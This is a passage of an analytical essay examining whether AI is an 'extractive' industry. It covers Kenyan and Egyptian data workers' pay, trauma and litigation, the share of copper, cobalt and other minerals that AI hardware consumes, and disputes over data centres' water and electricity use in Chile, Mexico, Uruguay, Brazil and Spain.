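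The larger problem is that the worker had agreed to a different job. The contract described it as "Swahili customer service representative grade A", and the company had said at hiring that it would only involve translation. The actual job was content moderation, some of it potentially traumatic. The argument that workers know their own interests assumes that they know what the job is, and someone willing to translate for 30,000 shillings might have refused to watch killings for the same pay.

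The defenders' best evidence comes from Egypt, where data work pays about a fifth more per hour than the average job. At $1.22 an hour, a worker who found 193 hours a month would earn $235, while the average salary is $195. But the workers spend only about 12 hours a week on the platforms and earn $59 a month, which is 40% of the minimum wage. For the nearly half who have another job, this can be decent extra income. Yet three quarters of the workers said they needed the platforms to pay their bills.

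A living wage, which covers a household's basic costs, is harder to compare because it depends on family size and rent. Still, 47% of the Egyptian workers' households had a total income of less than 8,000 pounds ($169) a month, little more than one minimum wage. Most of those households probably fell short of a living wage by any reasonable calculation.

### What the wage leaves out

Platforms pay workers for finished tasks but not for the time they spend looking for them. In Egypt, 51% of the women and 38% of the men checked for new work more than once a day. Workers' income also varies widely from month to month, and they can lose the payment for a finished task if the client rejects it. According to *The Consensus Trap*, annotators therefore try to guess the answer the client wants, even when they think it is wrong. This is bad for both the worker and the model, because the annotations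 then reflect the client's opinions instead of the local judgment the client paid for.

**Psychological injury.** Of the 134 Kenyans, 89 saw graphic material at work, 60 of them every day. Economists expect unpleasant or dangerous jobs to pay more than similar safe ones, because otherwise people would choose the safe ones. Wilson and colleagues found no such premium, even among workers with similar hours and experience. The sample is too small to rule out a modest premium, but a large one would probably have shown up. The lack of a large premium suggests that the workers had few safe alternatives or didn't know what the work would involve. In the union's survey, 54 of 63 people reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a former university science teacher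 who took a job moderating Facebook for Sama and within a few weeks was seeing the faces of his friends.

**Sudden loss of work.** On 16 April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Short contracts expose individual workers to the same risk. The audit found that Sama had renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Scale AI left Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

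The two Sama workers had signed confidentiality agreements that remain in force for five years after the job ends. The agreements bar them from discussing even their own hours, tasks and performance targets, and the company can ask a court to silence them. Companies have good reasons to protect users' private posts, but little reason to keep working hours secret. Such clauses also weaken the case for leaving the matter to the market, because applicants can't avoid bad employers if former staff can't warn them.

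### What happens as the work changes

Developers increasingly use models to produce and check training data. Wilson and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4, whose pretraining data was about 40% synthetic, meaning that other AI models had generated it. The work developers still want from people is often harder. OpenAI mentions examples made with experienced professionals in its summary of its training data. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its specialist team tenfold.

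Tubaro cites a business forecast that the market for data services will grow from $3.77 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2030. This growth may not help the people in the surveys, because demand for cheap labelling could collapse if the money shifts to better-paid work. A million dollars buys about 667,000 hours of work at $1.50 an hour, but fewer than 17,000 hours at $60.

Some of today's data workers could do the specialist jobs. In Egypt, 60% of them have a science or technical degree, and one wondered whether to leave an engineering degree off their profile. But several believe that platforms offer them less because of their nationality. One said that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad, though this is probably an extreme case. If clients do set pay by country, Egyptian engineers may get specialist work but still be paid less for it than engineers elsewhere.

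Content moderation may be harder to automate fully than simple image labelling, since people still have to check the difficult cases. The remaining work could then be more disturbing, with fewer easy posts in between. This is a guess, but it is a reason for moderators to negotiate over their exposure to disturbing material as well as their wages. For people who label simple images, falling demand for their work is now a bigger threat than low pay, because losing a bad job is worse than keeping it if nothing replaces it.

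### Does "extraction" add anything?

On this evidence, much outsourced moderation in Kenya can fairly be called exploitation. The companies hired people with few alternatives, concealed what the job was, paid them no visible premium for the harm and then restricted what they could say about it. The term is less certain for platform work in Egypt, and it is a poor fit for an Argentine graduate with a good main job.

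Sara Marcucci, founder of the AI and Planetary Justice Alliance, says in Truthdig's *Can AI Be Just?* that the industry extracts human labour and knowledge as well as minerals. The strongest case for calling data work extractive is that of content moderators injured by what they watch. Labelling images for a day takes a day of the worker's time, but watching violence for a year may leave a person less able to do any job afterwards. The employer has then, in a sense, used up something the wage didn't cover, and families and public clinics pay for the damage. "Occupational injury" describes this just as well, however, and it points to compensation, limits on exposure and medical care.

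Tighanimine and colleagues call both coal mining and the technology industry extractive, but their comparison is between data workers and miners, who were also poorly paid and easy to replace until their unions helped to create modern labour law. The miners won their argument as exploited workers, without anyone needing to liken them to the coal.

### What workers have won

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union in Nairobi, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Two lawsuits were already under way. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for about $2.20 an hour, had sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging human trafficking and poor mental health support. Sama called the allegations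 "disappointing and inaccurate", the Centre reports. In the second case, from 2023, about 185 moderators say they lost their jobs for organising a union, and that Majorel, the firm that took over the work and is now part of Teleperformance, then refused to hire them.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims because it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. It lost in the labour court in April 2023 and again on appeal in 2024, as Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reports. This is probably the most important result so far, because it means a client can't avoid a trial simply by using a contractor. In June 2023 a judge held that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign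 group that supports the moderators. The court also ordered Meta to provide psychological care for them and told the government to review how the law protects digital workers (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*).

Collecting money under these rulings has been much harder. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* says that Meta and Sama ignored orders to keep paying salaries during the case. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. That December a judge found that Meta had not paid the wages but had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

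The moderators expected rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. In April it instead ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators are asking for $1.6 billion, Newsday reports, or over $8 million each. This figure reflects their lawyers' opening position more than what a court would award. Another 30 former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

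General labour law may do more for data workers than the famous cases. In July 2026 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled against a county government that had kept staff on repeated short contracts to deny them the rights of permanent employees (Kamau, 2026, *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*). A moderator whose contract has been renewed many times could try the same argument, though an outsourcing firm would answer that its work does end when the client leaves. Another Kenyan ruling allows outsourced workers to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*), but that helps only where an agreement has been negotiated.

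Public pressure has had mixed results. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, found that Sama at first met none of its standards. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but fell to three in the next assessment.

*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, wants compensation for data workers and tighter rules for outsourcing firms. Kenya can impose such rules, but it can't make foreign clients stay, and the 1,108 people at Sama lost their work because of one client's decision. This weakens any government that regulates alone. Rules in the clients' own countries, like the French and German supply-chain laws, are harder to escape by moving the work. The audit is a small example, since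 Kenyan workers got copies of their own contracts only because of a European law.

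## How much mining does AI cause, and who gains from it?

Countries with ore might have more bargaining power over the AI industry than countries that sell labour, because a client can take its moderation work out of Kenya in a few months but cannot move a cobalt deposit out of Congo. That depends on how much of their ore goes into AI, and on who earns the money between the mine and the chip.

### Data centres' share of demand

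The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to need a small share of most minerals. *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, by the investment research firm the Oregon Group, reports four of the agency's estimates. Its gallium estimate roughly matches the one in the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), which is up to 10% of today's supply.

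| Mineral | Data centres' demand in 2030, as a share of world demand in 2024 | Would extra demand mean more digging? |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2% (512,000 tonnes) | Yes, in time |
| Silicon | 2% (75,000 tonnes) | Yes, though the raw material is common |
| Rare earths | 3% | Yes |
| Gallium | 11% | Very little |

These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email, although The Oregon Group's headline mentions only AI. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that AI will account for nearly 70% of data-centre demand by the end of the decade. If copper use follows the same split, AI would account for about 1.4% of copper demand. The estimates date from 2025 and may turn out too low, because companies have since announced much more construction.

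The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) shows what is driving the growth in mining instead. In 2025 the energy sector, which includes electric cars, batteries, power grids and wind turbines, accounted for about 75% of the growth in demand for key energy minerals, up from 70% in 2024. Data centres, phones, buildings and everything else shared the remaining quarter. (Some of the new grid copper does serve data centres, so the split understates their role a little.)

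Data centres' share of demand for a mineral can also differ from their share of new mining. Gallium has the highest figure in the table, but the IEA notes that refiners mainly recover it as a by-product of zinc and aluminium. If data centres want more, refiners can extract it from ore they already process, without anyone opening a gallium mine. Data centres account for a small share of copper demand, but miners dig for copper deliberately, and the IEA expects existing and announced projects to fall 25% short of demand in 2035. Extra demand from data centres would then raise the price, which would encourage new mines and also make other buyers use less. To the extent that other buyers use less, AI would be taking copper from power grids and electric cars and causing less mining than its share suggests.

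### The metal in one training run

Researchers can also trace a single AI model back to the metal in its hardware. Falk and colleagues took apart and ground up an Nvidia A100, the graphics card that many developers used to train models in the early 2020s, and found 32 elements. The card contained 1,374 grams of copper, most of it in the heat sink, which carries heat away from the chip. It also contained 0.55 grams of silver, 0.04 grams of gold, 0.07 grams of lithium and less than 0.02 grams of cobalt.

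To attribute some of that metal to one model, they multiply the mass of each element in a card by the share of the card's working life that the training used up:

**metal for a run = metal per card × (operations in the run ÷ operations a card performs in its life)**

Tucano 2, a family of small Portuguese language models, makes a convenient example. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, estimate that the ten training runs behind it used up 0.307 kilograms of copper. The arithmetic goes as follows:

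1. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 2.95 × 10²² in three years of continuous work.
2. Training never reaches that speed, because cards wait for data and for one another. At the 60% that Corrêa and colleagues assume, a card delivers about 1.77 × 10²² useful operations in its life.
3. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in the model and each token of text. Added up over the ten runs, this comes to about 3.96 × 10²¹.
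4. The runs therefore used about 22% of one card's life, and 22% of 1.374 kilograms is 0.307 kilograms.

That is about as much copper as a short length of household cable. But three of the Tucano models started from Qwen3, a model family that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Training those three base models adds 105.63 kilograms of copper, more than 300 times the first figure. Both totals are defensible, because the Portuguese project used Qwen3, but Alibaba would have trained it anyway and many other teams have built on it. If a thousand teams shared responsibility for the base models equally, each would account for about 100 grams of their copper.

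Falk and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI has not published the size of the training run, so they used an outside estimate of 1.73 × 10²⁵ operations. They also assumed that the cards ran at about 35% of their peak speed.

| What the estimate counts | A100 lifetimes used up | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Tucano 2, ten runs | 0.22 | 0.3 kg |
| The same, plus three Qwen3 base models | 77 | 106 kg |
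| GPT-4, if cards last three years | 1,676 | 2.3 tonnes |
| GPT-4, if cards last one year | 5,029 | 6.9 tonnes |

A different method gives a similar result. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, start from a reported 57 million hours of A100 use. If each card lasts three years, this equals the full lifetimes of about 2,170 cards, which corresponds to 3 tonnes of copper. They also find that making the hardware causes nearly all of the metal depletion from training GPT-4 but only 20% of the carbon emissions, so cleaner electricity does almost nothing to reduce mining.

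Three tonnes is very little for an industry that sells about 26 million tonnes of copper a year, or three tonnes roughly every four seconds. At the average Gudynas uses, 348 tonnes of material moved per tonne of copper, GPT-4's 2.3 tonnes would still mean moving about 800 tonnes of rock and soil. Falk and colleagues describe the footprint more alarmingly, as up to 7 tonnes of toxic elements. Almost 99% of that is copper, which they list as toxic because its dust and fumes can harm miners and smelter workers, though most readers probably picture lead or arsenic.

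### What such estimates leave out

The method counts only the final training run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Less than 4% of the computing went into training the final versions, and the rest went into experiments, failed runs, debugging and tests. The ratio of total to final computing was about 6.5 for the fairly standard language model inside Moshi and about 40 for the novel speech model. If GPT-4's development fell somewhere in that range, its copper would come to between 15 and 92 tonnes. Tucano 2 has the same gap on a smaller scale. Its training runs used only 18% of the project's tracked electricity, and most of the rest went into generating synthetic text. The method also ignores the cards worn out by answering users' questions after release.

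The bigger omission is the copper outside the card. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) reports that Nvidia's sales of AI cards rose from around 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million in each quarter of 2025. Four million cards with as much copper as an A100 would contain about 5,500 tonnes, or about 1% of the 512,000 tonnes that the IEA expects data centres to need in 2030. The years differ and newer cards may contain more copper, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. Most of the copper must be in cables, transformers, cooling equipment and servers. Counting the metal in chips is therefore a poor way to estimate how much copper mining AI causes.

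The laboratory found 32 elements, but no gallium, tantalum or rare earths, although its procedure was suited to detecting gallium and tantalum. The gallium in the IEA's forecast is presumably in other equipment, such as the electronics that convert power.

Morand and colleagues (2026) estimate metal depletion for Nvidia cards since 2013, weighting each metal by its scarcity. They find that the total per card has hardly changed, but this is mostly because they assign every card the same fixed amount for its heat sink, circuit board and casing, taken from the A100, and those parts account for nearly all the metal. Their study does show the effect of rising sales. The cards sold in the year to September 2024 used up as much metal as about 591,000 people, or less than 0.01% of the world's population, could use in a year if everyone kept within the planet's limits.

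### Cobalt and lithium

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists cobalt from Congo and lithium among the materials that make AI hardware damaging at the mining stage. Crawford and Joler also began their account of the supply chain with these two metals. But chips contain almost none of either. Four million A100s, a year's worth of Nvidia cards, would contain about 66 kilograms of cobalt and 290 kilograms of lithium. If an electric car's battery contains five kilograms of cobalt, those cards contain as much cobalt as 13 cars.

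Data centres use more lithium in their back-up batteries, which keep servers running until generators start. If companies built 20 gigawatts of data centres in a year and gave each one 15 minutes of back-up power (both numbers are assumptions), they would need 5 gigawatt-hours of batteries. That is about 0.3% of the more than 1,500 gigawatt-hours that the world bought in 2025. If these data centres ran on solar power and stored it for the evening, four hours of storage would take 80 gigawatt-hours, or about 5%.

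Cobalt is less exposed to this kind of growth. The IEA has lowered its expectations for cobalt demand because battery makers are switching to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt. Phones and laptops do contain cobalt, but most people who open a chatbot on a phone would have bought the phone anyway.

On these figures, AI is responsible for well under 1% of the harm around Congo's cobalt mines, and probably for less than 1% of the harm around the salt flats of the Andes so far. The harm is serious. Falk and colleagues cite research showing that toxic metals in the soil and water of many African mining regions far exceed the World Health Organization's limits for drinking water. The lithium mines that the Lickan Antay oppose began expanding years before ChatGPT, mostly to supply car batteries. Cobalt mining is the clearest case of extractivism in Gudynas's strict sense,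 but it is one of the weakest cases against AI because AI's share of the harm is so small.

Copper connects AI to Congo more plausibly than batteries do. Much of the country's cobalt comes from the same ore as its copper, and the IEA reports that new copper projects, particularly in Congo and Zambia, have narrowed the copper shortage it expects in 2035. A company that buys cables and transformers for a data centre helps pay for such projects. Critics studying AI's effects on Congolese villages should probably examine data centres' wiring before their batteries.

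### From ore to chip

Copper producers receive very little of what an AI chip sells for. At $12,000 a tonne, a round number close to early 2026 prices, the copper in one A100 is worth about $16, while the card sold for roughly $10,000 when new. If the price of copper tripled, the copper in each card would cost about $32 more, or 0.3% of that sale price.

Latin America mines around 40% of the world's copper. Companies there crush and concentrate the ore, then often ship the concentrate to smelters abroad, which turn it into metal. Smelters used to charge mines a fee for this. In the annual negotiations for 2026, the benchmark fee was zero, the lowest ever, and on the open market the fee has been negative since 2024, so smelters pay the mines. Chinese companies have built so many smelters that China's share of world capacity rose from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025. There isn't enough concentrate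 to supply all the smelters, so they depend on selling by-products. Nearly all of that $16 therefore goes to the owner of the mine, and the mining country keeps whatever it collects in taxes, royalties and wages. A 5% royalty would give the government about 80 cents per card.

This is a problem for the long-standing hope that a country can escape extractivism by processing its own ore, as García Linera planned for Bolivia. Latin America refines only about a fifth of its key energy minerals (lithium is the exception). The IEA estimates that if the region refined the rest locally and processed two thirds of its copper, the value it generates from minerals could rise by nearly 50%, to about $220 billion a year by 2035. That figure is not profit, though, and the IEA also finds that a refining project outside the dominant country costs between 20% and 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.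 A government that opened a copper smelter now would also be entering a business that has lost its main source of income.

Most of the money in AI hardware is made after the metal stage. The 512,000 tonnes of copper that data centres may need in 2030 would cost about $6 billion at the same price, less than 1% of Crawford's $680 billion figure for data-centre spending in 2026. Control over a scarce stage of production matters far more than the weight of metal supplied. China refines 95% of the world's gallium and restricts its export, and European buyers now pay about five times the Chinese domestic price.

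### Congo's export quotas

Congo has tried to use the same kind of control over cobalt. It restricted exports and then introduced a quota, a cap on how much companies may ship. Between January 2025 and April 2026 the price of cobalt rose by around 130%, and the IEA attributes the rise largely to these restrictions. (Part of it was a recovery, because battery metals had slumped in 2023 and 2024.)

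After a 130% price rise, each tonne sells for 2.3 times as much, so Congo earns more in total as long as it exports more than about 43% of its earlier volume (1 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.43). If a quota cut exports in half, revenue would rise by about 15%, and the country would keep the rest of the ore in the ground to sell later. Earning more from less mining is close to what Gudynas recommends, and it counters the economists' claim that poor countries must accept the world price.

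The quota has two weaknesses. First, high prices give buyers a reason to leave. Car makers can switch to batteries without cobalt, and buyers can turn to Indonesia, which produces cobalt along with its nickel. The IEA now projects that cobalt supply will fall more than 25% short of demand in 2035, up from just over 15% in its previous outlook, and buyers who believe that forecast will start looking for alternatives now. Second, a quota doesn't add refineries or determine who gets the extra revenue. People who dig cobalt by hand could lose work when exporters buy less, and a quota doesn't direct any money to the villages beside the mines. Requiring companies to process some of the metal in Congo would do more to change what the country exports, but it would face the same high costs as the Latin American plans.

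The quota is close to useless for bargaining with AI companies, because they use so little cobalt that they would barely notice a tenfold price increase. Its real targets are car and phone makers.

### Is a small share an excuse?

Critics can rightly reply that a 2% share of a harmful industry still carries responsibility. If every buyer with a 2% share were excused, fifty buyers could cause all the damage and nobody would be responsible. The small share also makes the duty cheap to meet. If cleaning up copper mines and compensating their neighbours added 10% to the price of the metal, copper for data centres would cost about $600 million more in 2030, less than a thousandth of what companies expected to spend on data centres in 2026.

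By the same reasoning, however, a buyer with 2% of the demand owes about 2% of the remedy, and the makers of cables, cars and buildings owe most of the rest. This supports supply-chain laws that cover all large buyers of metal, but it isn't a good reason to call AI in particular an extractive industry because of the mining it causes.

Growth is a better argument for paying special attention to AI. Nvidia's card sales rose fivefold in under three years. If data centres' use of copper also rose fivefold after 2030 while other demand stood still, their share would go from 2% to about 10%. *Measured from the feed* (2026) models mass adoption of AI video, with the volume of video growing 60-fold between 2026 and 2030 and the number of cards growing with it. Those cards would need far more metal than today's do. The model leaves out limits on supply, though, and those would probably constrain growth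 long before the mines ran short. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips already took about 90% of both the world's fastest memory and its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, but only 12% of the advanced processors themselves.

AI's demand for metals is also harder to justify on environmental grounds than that of some larger buyers. The copper and lithium in an electric car replace petrol that its owner would otherwise burn. Morand and colleagues point out that AI cards add to existing equipment and replace nothing. That may change if AI helps engineers design better batteries, but so far such savings are harder to document than the added cards.

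Companies could cut the metal they need without training fewer models. Keeping cards for three years instead of one reduces the number needed by two thirds, by Falk and colleagues' method, and so does raising their useful speed from 20% to 60% of the peak. Doing both would cut it by 89%. Developers have a financial reason to raise the useful speed, because idle cards waste money. They have less reason to keep cards longer, since a new card does more work for the same electricity and the price of metal, with copper at $16 a card, gives them almost no incentive to keep the old one.

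## Do data centres take more from their host regions than they give?

A data centre's copper can come from anywhere, but its cooling water and most of its electricity come from the surrounding region. Critics therefore look for AI's extractivism in places like Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the outskirts of Santiago, Chile, where Google applied in 2019 to build a $200 million data centre. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* made the case famous, partly because of a mistake about units.

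### A thousand times too much

Hao first wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents of Cerrillos. She got there in three steps:

1. Google's environmental filing allowed for up to 169 litres of water a second. Over the 31,536,000 seconds in a year, that comes to 5.33 billion litres.
2. The local water utility, answering a freedom-of-information request, put residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946 litres.
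3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,045.

The utility had written "litres" where it meant cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. If 88,000 people had shared 5.1 million litres for a year, each would have had 0.16 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, which is less than a glass of water. With the right unit, each used about 159 litres a day, which is normal. Residents therefore used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, and the data centre's maximum was 1.05 times that.

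The blogger Andy Masley found the error. Hao replied in a comment under his article that the figure had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean colleague had asked the utility whether it had confused its units, but got no answer. Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the case then told them that the figure was right. Other people in Chile had probably been repeating the mistake for years. Hao published her correction in December 2025, and the book now says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

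### How much would Google really have used?

Masley's other objection is that 169 litres a second was the most Google could have drawn. Companies ask for enough water to cool every server on the hottest days, and normally use much less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission for about the same daily maximum and used 275 million gallons (1.04 billion litres) in a year, about 20% of what that maximum would allow. Masley also compares the data centre with the 54.1 billion litres the utility sold in 2019, which served about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and its neighbours.

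This is a reasonable method, but some of his figures disagree. He rounds the expected use up to a million gallons a day, which is 26% of the maximum and not 20%. He converts this correctly to 3.8 million litres a day but then gives a yearly total of 1.767 billion litres, when 365 days would come to 1.39 billion. His estimate that the data centre would add 3% to the utility's sales depends on the wrong total. His claim that it would use 0.22 times as much water as Cerrillos seems to come from taking 3% of 650,000 people and dividing by 88,000. The recalculated ratios are:

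| Assumed use | Litres a year | Compared with Cerrillos residents | Share of the utility's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's maximum | 5.33 billion | 1.05 times | 9.8% |
| 20% of the maximum | 1.07 billion | 0.21 times | 2.0% |
| Masley's million gallons a day | 1.39 billion | 0.27 times | 2.6% |
| Masley's yearly total | 1.77 billion | 0.35 times | 3.3% |
| Figure in some press reports | 7 billion | 1.37 times | 12.9% |

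The corrections slightly strengthen his argument that the effect on the utility would have been small. But they all rest on one site in Oregon, and he probably overstates how much hotter it is there. He compares 88°F in The Dalles with 71°F in Cerrillos, but the first looks like an average afternoon high and the second like a 24-hour average. Summer afternoons in Santiago reach about 86°F.

Google's data centre in Quilicura, on the other side of Santiago, has run since 2015 and offers a local check on Masley's 20%. Gadget Review's *Chile's AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry* reports that Google has rights there to 50 litres a second, or 1.58 billion litres a year, and used 461 million litres in 2024, which is 29% of that. Oman Observer's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centres* puts the site's use at about a billion litres a year, which would be 63%.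 At those rates, Cerrillos would have used between 1.6 and 3.4 billion litres a year, so Masley's figure may well be too low.

Oman Observer gives 7 billion litres a year as the figure for Google's original plan, and Nearshore Americas attributes it to court documents. But the court's ruling gives a maximum of 169 litres a second, which is too low to produce 7 billion litres in a year. Gadget Review gives a different flow for Cerrillos, 228 litres a second, which works out at 7.19 billion litres a year. Perhaps 228 was the total of Google's water rights and 169 the most it planned to pump, but this is a guess.

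Hao has kept the maximum in her book because researchers don't agree on what discount to apply to a data centre that doesn't exist yet, so any discount would be speculation, and because companies can ask for more water later. In Aragón, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the authorised water consumption of three existing data centres by 48%, citing heatwaves. That request is good evidence for her side, because a company that used only a fifth of its allowance would have no reason to ask for more.

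### The aquifer

Both Hao and Masley compare the data centre with the public water supply, but Google didn't plan to draw on that supply. According to the ruling by the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that heard the case, Google's subsidiary would have pumped untreated groundwater from three wells on its own land. The most important number is therefore how much water the aquifer could spare.

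The aquifer could probably spare very little water. By 2010 the state had already granted rights to more water than the aquifer could sustainably provide, and in 2019 it banned new ones. Google had bought older rights and moved them to Cerrillos. On 31 January 2020 the national water agency objected that it could not rule out serious harm from a 60-centimetre fall in water levels. The environmental agency asked for clarification, and a week later the water agency reversed its position. It reasoned that nobody had paid the fee for unused water rights since 2007, so the previous owners had presumably been pumping the same water and the data centre would change nothing.

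This argument is sensible if it is true, because an aquifer is no worse off when a company takes over a farm's well and pumps the same amount. But the water agency admitted that it had no field evidence, and in February 2024 the court found the agency's position contradictory. The court partly annulled the project's approval and held that, because the aquifer was so vulnerable, the assessment had to consider the worst case, including climate change.

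Hao is right to use the maximum for deciding whether to permit a project, but Masley's estimate is a better guide to what would happen in an ordinary year.

### Trading water for power

In 2022, while the case was in court, Google proposed cooling the site with air. It dropped the original design in September 2024 and returned in June 2026 with an air-cooled one. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026), the new plan has 63 cooling units that consume no water.

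Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A cooling tower removes that heat by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 0.7 kilowatt-hours. Air-cooled equipment works more like a household air conditioner, using compressors and fans to push the heat outside. The extra demand for electricity is greatest on hot afternoons, when other people's air conditioners are also running. According to an article in Undark, a company that saves water pays a higher power bill and usually causes more greenhouse gas emissions.

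A rough calculation suggests that air cooling saves water overall, even counting the water evaporated at the power station to supply the extra electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. At the industry average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would evaporate about 1.6 billion litres. If air cooling added 10% to its electricity use (an assumption, since the penalty depends on climate and design), it would save 18 litres of water for each extra kilowatt-hour. A coal or nuclear power station evaporates only about two litres per kilowatt-hour generated. In a dry region with clean electricity, air cooling is clearly the better choice.

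Electricity is a larger problem than water. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA projects 1,000 in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The 2030 total would still be only about 3% of the world's electricity, but the demand is concentrated in a few places. Pulitzer Center's *The Backyard of AI* (2025), an investigation with the Spanish newspaper *El País*, reports that Amazon's sites in Aragón will use over 10.8 terawatt-hours a year when complete, more than the whole region uses now. A city can manage a data centre that needs 2% of its water, but one that doubles a region's electricity demand can require new power lines and power stations, and other customers may have to pay for some of them.

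Air cooling also changes what the neighbours complain about. The residents' groups in Cerrillos now object to noise, heat and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The worry about heat is plausible, because air-cooled equipment warms the surrounding air directly, whereas much of the heat from a cooling tower leaves as vapour.

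### Five other places

Similar conflicts have arisen elsewhere in Latin America and in Spain, but the host governments have offered different things.

| Place | Largest known demand | What the government did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colón, Querétaro, Mexico | 25 million litres of water a year in Microsoft's name | Kept locations and consumption confidential | Running since 2024 |
| Canelones, Uruguay | 7.6 million litres of water a day in the first plan | Withheld the water figure until a court ordered its release | Under construction, air-cooled |
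| Eldorado do Sul, Brazil | 1.8 gigawatts of power | Simplified the environmental licence | Announced in 2024 |
| Patagonia, Argentina | Power and water in a dry region | Offered tax and customs benefits | Announced in October 2025 |
| Aragón, Spain | 10,800 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year | Sped up permits and made expropriation easier | Running and expanding |

In La Esperanza, a village in Querétaro just below one of Microsoft's sites, people sometimes go 15 days without running water. The local delegate, who represents eight communities, told reporters he hadn't known that data centres use water. The reporters found a permit that lets a Microsoft subsidiary pump 25 million litres a year for at least 13 years. They also found that a property company 500 metres away holds a permit for 575 million litres, and that a company linked to the University of Arkansas holds wells beside the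 La Esperanza site with rights to 600 million litres. They could not establish whether any of the water held by these two companies goes to data centres.

The investigation puts the aquifer's yearly deficit at 56.9 million litres, which looks like the Cerrillos mistake again. If it were right, the property company's permit alone would be ten times the deficit. Mexico's water agency normally reports aquifers in millions of cubic metres, so the deficit is probably 56.9 billion litres. Microsoft's permit would then equal 0.04% of it, and all the permits together about 2%. The outages seem to have begun before the data centres opened. A nearby shopkeeper said water had become scarcer especially since the pandemic, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon began operating in the state from May 2024.

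The secrecy is harder to defend than the water use. Companies often get their water through the industrial parks they rent from, so the public register doesn't show who uses it. The state's development secretary, Marco del Prete, said he had no authority to ask a data centre how it cools its servers. Permits in other names could hide a much larger total water use, and nobody outside the companies can check.

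Google's original plan for Canelones, Uruguay, called for about 2.8 billion litres of water a year. Masley's estimate that it would have used 0.3% of Montevideo's supply again assumes that Google would have used a fifth of its maximum. The full maximum would have been about 1.5%, which is still a small share, but it seemed much more significant during the 2023 drought, when Montevideo's tap water was salty.

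The plan that replaced it has had less scrutiny. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) quotes a campaigner who says that the government approved it in a hurry, which made its effects hard to assess. The article also describes an analysis of 25 years of satellite data, which found that a data centre belonging to Antel, the state telecoms company, is measurably warmer than its surroundings. Google's site is 11 kilometres away and will be five times as large, yet its environmental assessment didn't mention heat. (Satellites usually measure the temperature of surfaces, and any large roof gets hot in the sun, so the finding doesn't show how much warmer the air is for neighbours.)

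The Brazilian company Scala plans an "AI City" in Eldorado do Sul, a town that flooded disastrously in 2024. It would cost at least $50 billion. The federal energy ministry has authorised 1.8 gigawatts of power for the project, about as much as a city of six million people uses. Running at that capacity all year, the site would use 15.8 terawatt-hours, or 1.6% of what the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. Global Voices cites reporting that the state agreed to license the project without a full environmental impact study or public hearings.

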